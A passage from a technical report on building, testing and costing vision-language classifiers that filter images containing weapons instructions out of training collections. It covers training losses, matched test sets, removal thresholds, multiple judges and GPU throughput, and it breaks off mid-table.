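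The second stage uses 1,908 boundary pairs, with one forbidding and one allowing policy in each. Ordinary training treats the two halves of a pair as unrelated examples. Song and colleagues added a pair loss that compares them directly:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(forbidding policy) − s(allowing policy)])

Here s is the model's score for answering "unsafe", and m is the margin by which the forbidding policy should raise that score. Suppose m is 1. If the model scores the image at 2.0 under the forbidding policy and 1.7 under the allowing one, the difference is 0.3 and the loss is 0.7. If the difference reaches 1, the loss is zero. If the policy doesn't affect the model's score, both prompts score the same and the pair loss stays at m, however well the model recognises the image.

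The loss has three other terms. The first trains the model to give the exact answer, the second separates "safe" from "unsafe" on each prompt, and the third trains the model to name the right category. Changing the weights of the pair loss and the last two terms made little difference to the results.

Removing the pair loss lowered average F1 by 17.7 points for the 7B model, from 76.9 to 59.2, and by 10.6 points for the 3B model. The 7B model had already reached 72.9 after the first stage alone, so the second stage raised its score by 4.0 points with the pair loss and lowered it by 13.7 points without it. Showing a model the same images with opposite labels can evidently harm performance unless the training also compares the two.

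| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | F1, familiar policies | F1, unfamiliar policies | Paired score, familiar | Paired score, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 87.8 | 57.9 | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| After the second stage | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

The second stage improved the model on unseen policies but made it somewhat worse on those it had already seen. A developer with one fixed rule might reasonably stop after the first stage. The second stage is more useful if the rule is likely to change, for example if the developer might later decide to remove cutaways.

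Even after both stages, F1 falls from 86.8 on familiar policies to 67.0 on unfamiliar ones. Much of this drop seems to come from one odd policy. It covers a page where bank customers upload identity documents, and it blocks every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 15.3% of the 150 privacy examples right, which accounts for about 127 of its 301 mistakes on unfamiliar policies. Without those examples, its accuracy would be about 80%, compared with 86% on familiar policies. A rule against weapons instructions isn't reversed in this way, so the smaller gap is probably a better guide to how the model would handle one.

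Song and colleagues also trained the model to reason in writing before it answered. This lowered the 7B model's average F1 by 8.9 points in the first stage and by 12.3 in the second, where the reasoning version used reinforcement learning instead of the pair loss. General-purpose models benefited from reasoning on the same benchmark, so the result may apply only to small models fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. A detailed explanation of why a drawing is dangerous may also repeat the dangerous part, which is another reason to prefer short answers.

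The team lists 1.7 hours on four A100s for a first-stage run and 41 minutes for the second stage of the 7B model. The total is less than ten GPU-hours, so it is practical for a developer to train a dozen versions and compare them.

### How much training on one policy overfits

Most curators have only one policy, and training on one policy can make a model rigid. To test this, Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one of their five policies at a time and evaluated it on all five, from the permissive L1 to the strict L5. As before, the scores are accuracy for L1 and F1 for the others.

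| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot generalise across policies. The L1 row looks dramatic because every image is safe under L1, so a model trained on it learns only to answer "safe". Fine-tuning on L5 had a milder effect, raising the model's score on that policy by 14 points and lowering its L1 score by about seven, while the other scores hardly changed. This is fairly encouraging for a curator, because L5 is an unusual rule and the model learned it.

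Piao and colleagues' comparison with QwenGuard is stronger evidence of overfitting. They trained on the same LlavaGuard data as QwenGuard, but replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward when its verdict is correct.

| Model | LlavaGuard's test | UnsafeBench | SafeEditBench | General vision tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no safety training | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
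| QwenGuard-7B, fine-tuned | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning produced the best score on images like those in training but made the model worse elsewhere. Reinforcement learning avoided most of this decline, though it still left the model slightly worse than the untrained one on SafeEditBench, which tests how models handle changing policies. Song and colleagues' results agree, with SafeGuard-VL averaging a paired score of only 4.0 on their benchmark. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which was trained without reinforcement learning, scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench and 64.1 on UnsafeBench. Varied policies in the training data therefore seem to matter more than the choice between the two training methods.

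A curator with one rule may not mind a model that fails on other rules, but the same rigidity could also make the model fail on unfamiliar images. A model that has learned what the weapon diagrams in its training set look like may miss other kinds, and no training set will include every kind of weapon.

### Designing a training set for weapons instructions

The rule for weapons instructions depends mainly on whether the image explains a process and whether the product is a weapon. A training set needs examples of every combination of the two, or the model can learn a shortcut.

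| Group | Examples | Verdict | Shortcut it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | Assembly drawing for a weapon part | Remove | Keeping everything |
| Harmless procedures | Aspirin flow chart, furniture instructions, repair manual | Keep | Flagging every technical diagram |
| Weapons without procedures | News photograph, catalogue page, museum cutaway | Keep | Flagging every weapon |
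| Near-identical images | The same drawing with and without its steps | One of each | Judging by drawing style |
| Ordinary images | Landscapes, food, portraits | Keep | Flagging unfamiliar pictures |

Song and colleagues' first stage is a reasonable guide to proportions. A first version with 3,000 images might have 500 plain hazards, 500 ordinary images and 2,000 images close to the boundary. The boundary images should include many harmless technical drawings, since a web-scale collection contains far more of those than images of weapons.

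Reviewers should record the answers to the three factual questions as well as the verdict. VLMs can supply most answers about the process and the product, but someone who knows the subject needs to judge whether the detail is usable, at least for the boundary images.

Developers could make the near-identical images with the editing method behind SafeEditBench. When Piao and colleagues applied it to LlavaGuard's training images and used the edited images for reinforcement learning, the SafeEditBench score rose from 45.6 to 49.4. This modest gain put the score less than one point above the untrained model's. But the edits suit this task well, because removing the arrows, step numbers and measurements from an assembly drawing leaves a picture of the same object without the instructions.

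The developer should make these edits only by removing steps from hazardous drawings, because adding steps to harmless pictures of weapons would create new instructions. If only the safe versions are edited, the model may also learn to spot traces of editing. Making an irrelevant change to the hazardous versions, such as erasing a page number, should help prevent this.

Image resolution and duplicate removal could both ruin these pairs. If two drawings differ only in lettering that the image encoder blurs away, the model receives practically the same input with opposite labels. Wang and colleagues grouped images with a similarity above 0.95 and kept only the best one from each group, which is normally good practice but could delete one half of many pairs here.

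The pair loss could be adapted to these images. Song and colleagues keep the image fixed and change the policy, but a curator could keep the policy fixed and change the image:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(drawing with steps) − s(drawing without steps)])

This would push the model to base its score on the steps rather than the weapon or the drawing style. The change to the formula is small, but none of these papers tested it, so a developer should compare it with ordinary fine-tuning before relying on it.

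### Where hazardous examples could come from

Image generators are a poor source of training images for this task because a technical diagram is hazardous only if its details are right. Google used a generator for ShieldGemma 2, and its prompts were a good way to produce varied scenes, but a scene of someone firing a rifle only has to look violent to count as violent.

An AI-generated blueprint with meaningless labels and parts that don't fit together contains no usable instructions, so labelling it as a hazard would train the classifier to react to the look of a blueprint. If the generator were good enough to get the details right, the developer would be producing new weapons instructions, which is worse than having too few examples. Generated images are more useful as negative examples. A developer can safely produce thousands of pictures of soldiers, gun shops and even nonsense blueprints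 to teach the model that a technical look isn't enough to make an image hazardous.

Old military manuals, patents and hobby publications contain real examples of weapons instructions. Many are public and concern conventional weapons, so they add little risk if the developer handles them sensibly. But they tend to be scanned line drawings, and a model trained only on those might miss colour photographs or video frames.

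The developer's own training data may be the best source of examples. The developer already has it, and its images look like the ones the filter will have to judge. The developer could search it using the method from SafeVision's pipeline, in which a lightweight classifier proposes candidates, several VLMs check them, and people review what remains. If one image in 100,000 contained weapons instructions, finding 1,000 of them would mean searching at least 100 million images. Searching captions first, as Google did, would reduce the compute needed but would miss drawings with uninformative captions.

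Written examples can replace some images. Xu and colleagues added new categories to SafeVision by putting a definition and a few text descriptions in the prompt, partly because harmful images are hard to obtain. The 8B model did best with four descriptions and handled eight new categories about as well as general-purpose VLMs. The 2B model kept applying its old categories. The new categories included guns, cocaine and gambling, which are easy to recognise, so the method may work less well for subtler content, such as a usable procedure.

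### Who should hold the examples

Researchers usually publish their safety datasets so that others can check and improve on them. That is hard to justify for weapons instructions, because the dataset would gather diagrams that are difficult to find among billions of images into a labelled collection that people could use as a manual. The classifier needs protection too. Helff and colleagues warn that people could use LlavaGuard to collect unsafe content instead of removing it, and a classifier that detects weapons instructions well could be used to search for them in the same way.

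Xu and colleagues plan controlled access to their dataset, with the power to revoke it, and are considering not releasing the most sensitive categories at all. For weapons instructions, withholding the data is more important, because revoking access doesn't recover copies. Song and colleagues suggest that where image licences forbid redistribution, a release can contain labels and instructions for rebuilding the dataset. For weapons diagrams, such instructions would be nearly as harmful as the images, because they would list where to find them.

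The law may also limit who can hold such a collection. In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, certain information useful to terrorists. US export rules restrict sharing technical data about many weapons with foreign nationals, including any on the developer's own staff. A developer should get legal advice before collecting anything, and again before moving the collection to another country or to a cloud provider.

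For conventional weapons, a small team at the developer could probably hold the images on an isolated system and log who opens each one. For CBRN weapons, it seems better for the developer not to build a collection. A government laboratory that already holds such material could run the developer's classifier on it and return only the scores. The laboratory could also do the final fine-tuning, but the developer would then have to treat the resulting weights as sensitive.

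Custody of the data also affects which training methods are suitable. Before training SafeGuard-VL to give verdicts, Piao and colleagues trained it on captions in which a permissive VLM had restored the harmful details that Qwen2.5-VL left out. This worked well for general moderation, with the first stage scoring 67.0 on UnsafeBench, compared with 53.2 without the restored details. For weapons instructions, the same step would turn drawings into written instructions, which using yes-or-no labels avoids.

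### Training on proxy hazards

A developer can work out most of the fine-tuning method on a proxy, a harmless subject with the same structure as the dangerous one. Rathi and Radford used medical text as their proxy. For images, the rule might be "flag pictures that explain how to build a bicycle, and keep other pictures of bicycles". Assembly sheets, cutaways and photographs of bicycles are easy to find, anyone can label them, and the team can publish the results. A method that can't separate building instructions from other pictures of bicycles is unlikely to do so for weapons.

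Proxies closer to real weapons cover more of the real problem. Toy blasters, stage props and medieval siege engines look like weapons or were once used as weapons, but instructions for making them pose little danger. A developer can use them to test whether the model separates instructions from pictures when the object looks alarming. For chemistry, a developer could use procedures for making common medicines or dyes and treat one arbitrary group of products as the hazard.

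Proxies could also supply most of the training data for the real classifier. Following Song and colleagues and the Shieldstral recipe, a developer could take a large set of harmless instructions and vary the product named in the rule. The same bicycle assembly sheet would break the rule "no instructions for making bicycles" and comply with the rule "no instructions for making clocks". A model trained on hundreds of such products would have to learn what an instruction is and match it to whatever product the rule names. "Weapon" would then be one more product, so the developer would need far fewer hazardous images.

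PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy fell by about seven points on unfamiliar policies, excluding the reversed privacy rule. That drop gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this approach might lose. The loss could be larger for weapons, because an unlabelled weapon part is harder to recognise than a bicycle, and a model cannot identify such a part if it has never seen one. The training would still need a small set of real examples to teach those parts, and a separate held-out set to test whether it had transferred.

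## Testing the classifier and setting the removal threshold

A classifier can do well on a test of weapons instructions by recognising things that often appear alongside them, such as weapons, laboratories or warning symbols. The test needs harmless images with the same features to rule this out. The developer also has to choose a score above which the filter removes an image, and this choice matters more than usual because hazardous images are rare.

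### Four matched groups

The test can center on a few hundred sets of four images. One set might contain an assembly drawing for a weapon part, a catalogue picture of the same weapon, an assembly drawing for a water pump, and a catalogue picture of the pump. The four images should come from similar publications and match in drawing style, scan quality and language. Otherwise the classifier could tell them apart by cues such as the yellowed paper of old military manuals.

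The table shows what share of each group three imaginary classifiers would flag.

| Group | Correct verdict | Weapon detector | Diagram detector | Useful classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, procedure | Remove | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Weapon, no procedure | Keep | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| No weapon, procedure | Keep | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| No weapon, no procedure | Keep | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weapon detector and the diagram detector both have perfect recall on hazards and 75% overall accuracy, so the developer couldn't detect the problem from either number. The developer should therefore report results for each group separately, giving recall for the weapons procedures and the share of images correctly kept in each of the other three groups.

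Another useful measure is the share of sets in which the classifier judges all four images correctly. Song and colleagues similarly give credit for a boundary pair only when both verdicts are right. On this measure, both detectors would score zero, and the useful classifier would score about 81% if its mistakes were independent (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95).

The test set needs separate images of laboratories and warning symbols, because a classifier could have learned to treat them as signs of either danger or safety. One phrase that Wang and colleagues used to collect training images, "a photo containing biohazard or chemical danger", probably matches many warning signs. Song and colleagues' drug policies, by contrast, can exempt an image if it has a laboratory or classroom setting. A model trained on rules like these might pass a hazardous procedure because it appears on a laboratory bench.

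The developer can test for both errors by editing images. Adding a warning symbol to the aspirin flow chart shouldn't change the classifier's result. Neither should cropping the laboratory out of a photograph of a hazardous procedure, as long as the procedure stays visible.

### Masking text and shrinking images

Next, the developer should repeat the test with all text in the images covered. Reviewers have to judge the masked copies again, since a drawing may no longer explain anything without its labels. If the classifier still flags drawings that have become useless, it is probably reacting to how they look. If it no longer flags drawings that someone could still follow, it depends on the words and will miss drawings without text.

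The reverse test is to print the name of a weapon at the top of a furniture assembly sheet. The classifier should still keep the sheet.

Masking a drawing's labels may change ShieldGemma 2's score too little, because the paper *ShieldGemma 2* leaves overlaid text out of the model's scope. If the labels make a drawing hazardous but the model's score is the same with and without them, the model is probably not reading them.

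Sometimes the model cannot read the labels. Chi and colleagues warn that Llama Guard 3 Vision's accuracy may vary with image size. The model's four 560-pixel tiles, arranged two by two, cover 1,120 by 1,120 pixels. An A4 page is 297 mm long, so each millimetre gets about 3.8 pixels. Capital letters 2.5 mm high are then about 9 pixels tall, which is small but usually readable. On an A1 engineering drawing, which is 841 mm long, the same letters are about 3 pixels tall, too few to tell most of them apart. A sharper scan doesn't help, because the model loses the extra detail when it rescales the image.

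The developer should save a copy of each test image at the model's input size and show it to the reviewers. If experts can't tell from the small copy whether a drawing contains usable instructions, more training is unlikely to help the classifier. The developer should report recall separately for the images experts can't judge at that size, so that errors caused by low resolution aren't blamed on training.

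One remedy is to cut large images into overlapping crops, score each crop at full resolution and keep the highest score. This takes more computation and creates more chances for a false positive. With nine crops and an independent 1% false positive rate on each, the classifier would flag 8.6% of harmless images.

If the model that will train on the images processes them at a higher resolution than the guard does, it could learn from lettering too small for the guard to read.

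### What public benchmarks cover

There appears to be no public image benchmark for weapons procedures. SafeAtlas-Bench, the test set that Wang and colleagues held out from SafeAtlas-VL, has 5,000 examples, but only 1,000 of them test whether a model can judge an image alone. The 8B SafeAtlas Guard put 241 of 294 "security threats" in the right category, but that count includes hacking as well as weapons, and written requests and replies as well as images.

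A multimodal test that follows the MLCommons definitions grades a model's reply to a picture and a question, and the picture itself may be harmless. *Beyond Text* (2025) provides public prompts about CBRN weapons, some of them as images. It tests whether a model can be led to answer harmful requests, so it doesn't label images by what a viewer could learn from them.

Developers will therefore have to build the hazardous group themselves and keep it private. They can take examples for the harmless groups from public science tests.

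The Virology Capabilities Test is a promising source of images for checking false positives. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it tests practical troubleshooting of virology experiments and belongs to a suite by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that 172 of its 279 questions require images and that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The images presumably show things that laboratory workers have to interpret, such as cell cultures and test results. A classifier that flags many of them is probably reacting to laboratory content in general rather than to weapons instructions. The questions may still have some dual-use relevance, so a specialist should check each image before counting a flag as a mistake. The developer may also need permission to use the images.

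Chemistry tests can supply harmless diagrams. *ChemVTS-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents each problem as a picture alone, as a picture with text, and in a written notation for molecules. The first two versions could serve almost unchanged as a masking test. The team found that models still struggle with the picture-only version, so a classifier may also do worse on masked images simply because it reads chemical diagrams poorly.

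*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to recognise chemicals from images of their structures and assess their hazards. Experts collected the images, some of which are noisy. A structural formula shows what a substance is but not how to make it, so under the rule against weapons instructions it stays in the training set, like the museum cutaway. Structures of toxic chemicals would be good test examples of a hazard without a procedure.

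For text-heavy procedures, a developer could use page images of ordinary published laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA, a text-only test of 82 questions, is also based on such protocols.

### Why 0.5 is an arbitrary threshold

An image's unsafe score depends on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and on the two constants in ShieldGemma 2's formula, T and α. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75 with T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used to test its earlier text guard in *ShieldGemma* (2024). Raising T to 2 lowers the score to 0.63, and raising α to 0.1 while leaving T at 1 lowers it to 0.70. A threshold of 0.72 would remove the image only with the original constants, so the developer has to fix the constants before choosing a threshold.

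A threshold of 0.5 is the exception, because for any T and α the score is above 0.5 exactly when "yes" is more likely than "no". This makes 0.5 a natural default, and *Shieldstral* uses it. But it isn't adjusted for how rare hazards are or how much worse it is to miss one than to delete a harmless picture.

The removal threshold should be lower when missing a hazard is worse, and higher when hazards are rarer than in the classifier's training data. Suppose a developer thinks that missing one hazard is as bad as deleting 1,000 harmless images. If the score were the true probability that an image is hazardous, the right threshold would be 1/1,001, or about 0.001. But a model trained on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless images will overestimate that probability in a collection where only one image in 100,000 is hazardous. Correcting for this raises the threshold to about 0.99.

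Real scores rarely follow such a simple pattern, so it is safer to set the threshold by measurement. The developer can score a validation set of known hazards, kept separate from the final test, and find the score that 90% of them exceed. The developer can then run the classifier on a random sample of the collection to estimate what share of all images exceeds that score. If the share is too large, raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more hazards, so the developer needs a better classifier or a second one.

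Published thresholds are a poor guide. Wang and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on validation data, which ranged from 20 to 65 on SafeAtlas Guard's 100-point scale, depending on the benchmark. In *ShieldGemma 2*, tuning the threshold improved F1 by only 0.8%, but between 32% and 67% of the images in those tests broke the rule. The threshold can matter more in a large collection where hazards are rare, because a small change in the false positive rate can change the number of harmless images removed by millions.

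Small differences in score are also weak evidence that one item is riskier than another. Wang and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of items that SafeAtlas Guard had scored. When the scores were less than 5 points apart, people judged the higher-scoring item riskier only 34% of the time, though many of the other answers were ties. When the scores were at least 50 points apart, they did so 97% of the time. Images just above or below the threshold are therefore good candidates for a second opinion.

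### A billion images and 10,000 hazards

The following example assumes a collection of a billion images, 10,000 of them hazardous, and a classifier with 90% recall and a 1.6% false positive rate. These rates are close to what Chi and colleagues report for Llama Guard 3 Vision when it judges written replies, and they are probably optimistic for images alone.

- The classifier flags 9,000 hazards and misses 1,000.
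- It also flags 1.6% of the 999,990,000 harmless images, or about 16 million.
- Its precision is 9,000 / 16,009,000, or about 0.06%. Roughly one flagged image in 1,800 is a real hazard.

Almost everything depends on the false positive rate. The table keeps recall at 90% and changes only that rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 113 million | 0.008% |
| 1.6% | 16 million | 0.06% |
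| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.9% |
| 0.0009% | 9,000 | 50% |

The top row uses the share of harmless images that ShieldGemma 2 flagged under its dangerous-content rule in Google's relabelled version of UnsafeBench. Those images came from a collection of unsafe and borderline images, so the rate on ordinary images should be much lower. ShieldGemma 2 had 100% recall, compared with 80% for GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3, but so few of the relabelled images were dangerous that the difference may be only one or two images.

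Losing 16 million images out of a billion would not necessarily be serious. At its strictest setting, the text filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a larger share of its documents without measurable harm to unrelated abilities. But false alarms will not be spread evenly across types of image. If the collection contained 20 million technical diagrams and half of the false alarms fell on them, the filter would delete 40% of the diagrams, and a model trained on the remaining images could be noticeably worse at reading diagrams.

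People can't realistically check every flag at this rate either. At five seconds per image, reviewing 16 million flagged images would take one person about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work.

The matched test is much too small to measure false positive rates this low. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier flags none of N harmless images, its true false positive rate is probably below 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore requires at least 3,000 randomly chosen images, and showing that it is below 0.0009% requires more than 300,000. These images should come from the developer's own collection, with any real hazards excluded from the count.

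Recall is even harder to measure in the collection itself. In this example, the 1,000 missed hazards are scattered among 984 million unflagged images, so reviewers would have to check nearly a million images to find one. A better method is to mix a few hundred known hazards into a copy of part of the collection, on an isolated system, and count how many the full pipeline removes. This test also catches ordinary faults, such as a step that shrinks images before the classifier receives them.

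### Adding a second judge

A second classifier can check the flagged images, so that the filter removes only those that both flag. Suppose the two classifiers have the same error rates and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Hazards removed | Harmless images removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 9,000 | 16 million | 0.06% |
| Both of two judges | 8,100 | 256,000 | 3% |
| All three judges | 7,290 | 4,100 | 64% |

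The second judge cuts false alarms by a factor of more than 60 but misses another 900 hazards. It adds fairly little compute because it only runs on the images that the first judge flagged. To limit the drop in recall, the developer can lower the first judge's threshold and rely on the second to reject more of the harmless images.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the judges make the same mistakes. If the second judge also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, 8 million would remain instead of 256,000. Shared mistakes are quite likely because many guard models start from the same few base models, train on labels from the same large models, and shrink images in similar ways. All of them could well flag an exploded view of a harmless gearbox.

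Wang and colleagues compared the combined verdicts of three guards with the labels in two public datasets, and their data shows that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. When all three guards classified a user's request as safe, the dataset label was unsafe 2.7% of the time. For replies, the figure was 6.6%. When all three classified a request or reply as unsafe, the label differed about 3.5% of the time for each type. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the datasets. None of the verdicts concerned an image on its own, so the shared error rate for weapons diagrams could be quite different.

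Judges that often disagree aren't necessarily independent in the useful sense either. If they disagree because they follow different policies, as with the four classifiers that Friedrich and colleagues ran, requiring agreement mainly lowers recall.

A developer can directly measure how much two judges' errors overlap. If each judge flags 300 of 2,000 harmless technical diagrams and their errors are independent, both would flag about 45 of the same diagrams. If they share 200, the second judge adds little. The developer should do the same calculation for missed hazards. When the judges tend to miss the same hazards, requiring both to agree loses less recall, but letting either one trigger removal offers less protection.

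The second judge should therefore work differently from the first. It could use another base model and look at full-resolution crops, or it could be a text classifier that reads the caption and any text extracted from the image. A text classifier would make quite different mistakes, but it can't confirm a hazard in a wordless drawing, so those images would need another check.

### Acceptance criteria

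The developer should set the passing marks before looking at the results, and people who did not assemble the training data should choose the test images. No published standard exists for this task, so the limits below are only suggestions. They apply to the whole pipeline, including any second judge.

| Measure | Suggested limit | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on weapons procedures | At least 90% | 300 or more |
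| Recall on each format, such as scans, photographs and screenshots | At least 75% | 50 or more of each |
| Weapons without procedures flagged | At most 5% | 300 or more |
| Harmless procedures flagged | At most 5% | 300 or more |
| Sets of four judged entirely correctly | At least 75% | 300 or more sets |
| Randomly chosen harmless images flagged | At most 0.1% | 100,000 or more |
| Known hazards removed after being mixed into the collection | At least 85% | 200 or more |

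With 300 hazardous images, a measured recall of 90% means the true recall is probably between 86% and 93%. With 100 images, the range widens to 83% to 94%.

The classifier in the billion-image example would fail because its false positive rate of 1.6% is 16 times the limit. Adding a second judge with independent errors would cut the rate to about 0.03%, well under the limit, but recall would fall to 81%. The developer would then have to lower both thresholds to regain recall, which would raise the false positive rate somewhat. If the judges shared half of their false alarms, the combined rate would be 0.8% and the pipeline would still fail.

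Passing these tests doesn't remove the need to look at what the filter deletes. Counting the hazards in a sample of removed images isn't very informative, since at the rates in the example a sample of 1,000 would contain a real hazard less than half the time. Reviewers will learn more from what the false alarms have in common. Several patterns suggest that something has gone wrong:

- Many of the images show soldiers, gun shops or museum displays. The classifier is probably detecting weapons.
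- Warning symbols, glassware or exploded views turn up far more often than in the collection as a whole.
- A large share comes from one kind of source, such as patents or appliance manuals, or is in one language.
- Nearly all the images contain large, legible text. The classifier may be missing wordless drawings and small labels.
- The filter removed one copy of an image but kept another copy at a different size. The verdict probably depends on resolution.

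Reviewers should also draw a random sample of technical diagrams from the original collection and check what share the filter removed. If the filter removed more than about 5%, it probably discards too many diagrams to be worth using, even if its overall false positive rate looks acceptable.

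## Throughput and cost for millions to billions of images

A guard model that takes a tenth of a second per image needs about 28 hours of GPU time for a million images and more than three years for a billion. A developer can split the work among many GPUs but still pays for every hour. The conversion is simple:

GPU-hours = seconds per image × number of images / 3,600

Helff and colleagues timed LlavaGuard's 0.5B version at 0.075 seconds per image, so a billion images take about 20,800 GPU-hours (0.075 × 1,000,000,000 / 3,600). Song and colleagues measured the other times in the table while running the guards on PolicyShiftBench.

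| Model | Time per image | GPU-hours per billion images | Days on 100 GPUs | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 75 ms | 20,800 | 9 | $42,000 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 134.0 ms | 37,200 | 16 | $74,000 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 163.9 ms | 45,500 | 19 | $91,000 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 277.9 ms | 77,200 | 32 | $154,000 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 3,300.3 ms | 917,000 | 382 | $1.8 million |

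The $2 per hour is an assumed price for renting one A100, the GPU used for these times. Rental prices vary widely between providers and change often, so a developer should substitute a current quote. The costs halve at $1 per hour and double at $4.

The running time of LlavaGuard's 7B version is less clear. Helff and colleagues describe the 0.5B model as "347% faster" than the 7B. Read literally, this means 4.47 times as fast, which puts the 7B model at 0.335 seconds per image and 93,000 GPU-hours per billion images. But people also use the phrase to mean 3.47 times as fast, which would give 0.26 seconds and 72,000 GPU-hours.

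The difference hardly matters for collections of a few million images. Friedrich and colleagues ran the 7B model on 7.94 million images, which would take 570 to 740 GPU-hours at these speeds and cost at most about $1,500.

Response times for hosted models can't be converted into GPU-hours, because the customer doesn't know what hardware handles a request or how many other requests share it. Song and colleagues measured about one second per image for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and six seconds for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer can send many requests at once, so the main limits are the provider's rate limit and price per token. At an illustrative $0.50 per million input tokens, a billion requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $500,000 before any charge for output tokens.

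### What the published times measure

The times in the table are rough guides to the cost of a large job. Helff and colleagues used a single A100. Song and colleagues ran their local evaluations on 80 GB A100s, with one GPU per model. Neither team gives the batch size (the number of images the GPU processes together) for its times.

Larger batches raise throughput because the images in a batch share each read of the model's weights. The model first processes the whole input (image tokens, policy and question) in parallel, then generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU has to read all the weights from memory. A 7B model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up about 14 GB, and an A100 reads roughly 2,000 GB per second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds. The read takes the same time for one image as for a batch of 50. A 200-token answer therefore needs at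 least 1.4 seconds for a single image, but only about 0.03 seconds of reading time per image in a batch of 50.

A curator can fill every batch, whereas moderation systems often handle one request at a time, so estimates based on single-request times understate how many images a GPU can process. Batching should help most for models with long answers. GuardReasoner-VL-7B might well run ten times faster in large batches, which would reduce its compute to about 92,000 GPU-hours per billion images.

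Models that answer in a few tokens gain less from batching because they spend most of their time processing the input, and a single image with a long policy can already keep much of the GPU busy. A twofold or threefold speed-up seems plausible for ShieldGemma 2 or PolicyShiftGuard, but a developer would have to measure it.

LlavaGuard's time of 0.075 seconds per image probably already includes batching. Its normal answer, including the rationale, may be 100 tokens long, and ordinary software would struggle to generate that many so quickly for a single image. Helff and colleagues also say that the small model's advantage grows with GPU memory, which would make sense if more memory allowed larger batches. LlavaGuard may therefore look faster than the other models in the table partly because the teams ran their tests differently.

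Published times can leave out work that a real job has to do. Song and colleagues report that a full evaluation of PolicyShiftGuard-7B on 2,000 examples took 12 to 13 minutes, or about 0.375 seconds per example, more than twice the listed 0.164 seconds. The 3B version took 10 to 11 minutes. For each model, the listed time per example leaves six or seven minutes of the evaluation unexplained. If that time was spent loading the model, it would be negligible over a billion images. If it was spent reading and preparing the images, the 7B model would need about 104,000 GPU-hours for a billion images instead of 45,500.

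A developer can settle this by timing the full pipeline on 100,000 images from the collection. At the speeds in the table, this test takes two to eight GPU-hours for every model except GuardReasoner-VL-7B.

### Image size and policy length

Processing the input takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter for each token. For a 7B model and an input of 1,000 tokens, that is 14 trillion operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion per second at 16-bit precision. A well-run job might reach half of that, and would then process the input in about 0.09 seconds.

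The number of image tokens often depends on the image's size. Qwen2.5-VL, the base model for PolicyShiftGuard, converts each square of 28 by 28 pixels into one token. An image of 560 by 560 pixels becomes 400 tokens, and doubling its width and height quadruples that to 1,600. The table estimates the cost of running a 7B model of this kind on an A100 at half its peak speed.

| Image size in pixels | Image tokens | Policy and question tokens | GPU-hours per billion images |
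|---|---|---|---|
| 560 × 560 | 400 | 200 | 15,000 |
| 560 × 560 | 400 | 1,000 | 35,000 |
| 1,120 × 1,120 | 1,600 | 200 | 45,000 |
| 2,240 × 2,240 | 6,400 | 200 | 165,000 |

These estimates leave out the image encoder and the attention computation, which grows faster than the number of tokens. Real costs will be higher, especially in the last row.

A prompt containing a single rule against weapons instructions, plus the question and other text around it, is around 200 tokens long. LlavaGuard's nine categories take far more tokens, as do the seven policies in each PolicyShiftBench prompt. The measured times for ShieldGemma 2 and PolicyShiftGuard are therefore probably longer than applying one rule would take.

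Resolution is harder to reduce, because the lettering in a large engineering drawing may be unreadable at 1,120 pixels. Processing every image at 2,240 pixels would take nearly four times as much compute, most of it used on photographs that have no small lettering. Cutting every image into nine crops would raise PolicyShiftGuard-7B's total from 45,500 to about 410,000 GPU-hours. It makes more sense to run the whole collection at low resolution and use the larger versions only for images that look like drawings or documents.

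Some models avoid this cost by using a fixed number of tokens per image. Gemma 3, the base for ShieldGemma 2, normally turns every image into 256 tokens. This makes the cost predictable, but an A1 drawing gets no more tokens than a thumbnail.

### Answer length and reasoning

Generating a longer answer can take far more time than processing a larger image. The table compares times for short and long answers from the same models. The SafeVision times come from Xu and colleagues, the SingGuard times from *SingGuard*, and the Qwen times from Song and colleagues. The first two sources don't name a GPU for their times, so only the comparison within each row is reliable.

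| Model | Short answer | Long answer | Ratio | GPU-hours per billion, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
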